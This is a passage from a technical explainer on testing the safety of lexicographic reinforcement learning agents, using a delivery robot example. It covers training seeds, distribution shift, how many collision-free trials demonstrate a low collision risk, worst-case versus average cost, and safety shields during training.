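| Lexicographic, tolerance 0.002 | 1 | 9.7892 | 1 of 2 |
| Task only | 20 | 9.8 | 1 of 1 |

The comparison with the safety-only agent is the most informative. A strictly lexicographic agent should be just as safe and do better on the task. If it has more collisions, the task reward is overriding safety somewhere. If its task value is no higher, the second objective has no effect. It is also useful to compare against a random agent, because in the Intersection task no trained agent had fewer collisions than a random one.

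To fill in the last column, the tester logs every decision and counts those where at least two permitted actions remain and their task values differ. A count near zero means that safety alone determines the behaviour, often because estimation errors have broken ties in safety value. A high count is harmless if the permitted actions are truly equally safe, so the log should also record how much safety value each choice gave up.

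The tester should then retrain the agent with several tolerances and slacks, including values ten times smaller and ten times larger than the intended one. The robot's collision rate jumps when the tolerance reaches 0.001, so a setting of 0.0009 would be fragile even though it gives the right policy. The tester can also multiply the task reward by 1,000 and retrain. If safety ranks first and the task second, the agent should behave exactly as before. If it takes more risks, the design is in effect a weighted sum of the two rewards.

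Each of these comparisons needs several training runs with different random seeds. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of safe reinforcement learning, found that confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and used ten. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a study of Atari games in which comparing averages over five runs per game produced false positives more than half the time. The same study recommends discarding the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. That makes comparisons of ordinary reward more reliable, but for safety the worst run may be the most important result, so the tester should report it. If one training run in ten ends with a dangerous policy, there is a 35 per cent chance that none of ten runs will show the problem. A 95 per cent chance of seeing it requires 29 runs.

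Good results under training conditions may not carry over to new ones. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes between changes in the starting state, the transition probabilities, the rewards and the observations. For the delivery robot, a tester could start it at the junction, make the floor slippery or shift its camera. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an agent in a small grid with an open gate, then tests it with the gate closed for the first few steps. A similar test for the robot would be to close the ramp and the lift. This test is important for any agent with slack, because losing its safest options can make it accept more risk.

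Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight algorithms on simulated diabetes patients of three types and three age groups. Policies that met their safety constraints in training often violated them on new patients. This happened in every family of algorithms, so a tester should expect it of lexicographic agents too until a test shows otherwise.

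### How many collision-free trials are enough

Most of these tests are too short to detect rare harm. Tomilin and colleagues evaluate each final policy over 128 episodes. A robot that always took the shortcut would have an 88 per cent chance of completing 128 trips without a collision.

Suppose the owner wants to show that the collision probability $p$ is below 0.001. The chance of $n$ independent trips without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. For a test with 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be at most 5 per cent when $p$ is 0.001:

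$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2$$

The robot therefore needs 2,995 trips without a single collision. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the same number for document-reading errors. A common shortcut for estimating this number, the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the risk limit. If the robot collides once during the test, the requirement rises to about 4,740 trips.

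The 95 per cent figure means that a robot whose true risk is 0.001 or more would pass the test at most one time in 20. A robot with a risk of 0.0001 would fail about 26 per cent of the time, so one failed test is weak evidence that a robot exceeds the limit. Retraining after each failure and testing again until a version passes undermines the result. If ten versions each have a risk of 0.001, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes. Testing for several kinds of harm together also takes more trips. For 95 per cent confidence about two kinds at once, dividing the allowed 5 per cent chance of error equally between them raises the requirement to 3,688 clean trips.

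Independence between trials is often the hardest condition to meet. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns object detection for vehicles, counts either a frame or a whole recorded sequence as one unit, depending on which can be treated as an independent draw. Thirty deliveries on the same day share the same people, lighting and floor, so a cautious tester might count each day as one trial. At that rate, 2,995 trials would take more than eight years.

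Breaking the accident into stages can reduce the number of tests needed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces this idea to multilevel splitting, which estimates a rare probability as a product of more common ones. Suppose every collision begins with someone stepping into the robot's path, and this happens on at most 2 per cent of trips. The robot then only has to avoid a collision in at least 95 per cent of those encounters, and 59 staged encounters without a collision are enough to show this with 95 per cent confidence. The tester must also measure how often people step into the path, allow for error in that figure, and make the staged encounters as difficult as real ones.

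### Averages and the worst case

Even a collision rate below 0.001 per delivery allows up to 1,000 collisions in a million deliveries. Most guarantees for lexicographic agents have the same limitation, because they concern expected values. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. A policy with a cost of 1,000 in each of three episodes and 0 in the other 125 would average 23.4 and count as safe.

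The tester should report the mean cost per episode, the mean over the worst few per cent of episodes, and the highest cost of any episode. If a single very bad episode is unacceptable, the designer should say so in the specification, for example by limiting the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a set level. No finite number of random trials can show that an event is impossible. Showing that requires a proof about a model of the environment, and the proof may not hold in the real environment if the model is inaccurate.

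### Protection during training

A shield uses such a model to stop an agent from taking dangerous actions while it learns. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two kinds. A pre-shield removes dangerous actions before the agent chooses, and a post-shield replaces a dangerous choice with a safe one. Post-shields work with any learning algorithm but can bias what the agent learns, because the reward may come from a different action than the one the agent chose.

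The shield first calculates the risk of each action, which is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. It then permits actions whose risk is at most a set threshold, or the least risky ones if none qualifies. These two steps are similar to the first two steps of lexicographic value iteration. With a threshold of zero, a shield for the delivery robot permits the side corridor, the ramp and the lift. The robot can then learn its task by ordinary Q-learning without trying the crowded corridor.

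Pranger and Könighofer trained agents on a slippery path beside lava, where the agent slid sideways with a probability of 0.1. The shielded agents rarely slid into the lava and earned high rewards early in training. An unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it kept falling in throughout training. The shield needs a model of everything relevant to safety, and the current software works only for small state spaces. The shield can't block harms missing from the model, such as the side impacts that the robot's bumper did not register.

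*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) examines shielding when some risk is allowed. A shield that guarantees an unsafe event never happens can check each action separately and still permit every safe policy. This doesn't work when the event is allowed with probability at most 0.0015. On the route with two junctions, such a shield would permit both shortcuts, and taking both would exceed the limit.

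They also prove that no shield can always enforce such a limit without ever interfering with a safe policy. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has an action certain to end in disaster, and the limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one room stays within the limit, but one that takes it in both rooms exceeds it. To prevent this, the shield has to block the action in at least one room, which also interferes with the safe policy that takes it only there. Heck and colleagues offer shields that enforce the overall limit and become more permissive as they process more of the agent's past decisions.

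If no full model exists, a known safe policy can provide some protection. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) falls back on one when its learned model is too uncertain. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove that, with high probability, every policy their algorithm runs during training keeps its expected cost within a limit, set for the whole episode or for single steps. The designer must supply a policy whose cost is known and strictly below the limit, so the limit cannot be zero. If the limit is 0.001 and the ramp is the known safe route, a robot that assumes the worst about an untried route could take that route on one trip in 1,000, and more often as it gathers evidence that the route is safe. Collisions can still happen, because "zero violation" refers to each policy's expected cost.

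Kwon and colleagues instead added a shield after training that predicted each patient's blood glucose and made actions with dangerous forecasts less likely. For two of the stronger algorithms, this increased the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13 to 14 per cent. The shield did not guarantee safety, because its penalties were finite and the policy could still choose a dangerous action. When glucose was between 60 and 80 milligrams per decilitre, small errors made the shield overreact, so it switched off its forecasts and relied on the original policy.

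An agent trained behind a shield has little or no experience of the actions the shield blocked, and may choose them if someone removes the shield. The owner should therefore keep the shield in place after training, run the 2,995 trips with it on, and record how often it intervenes.
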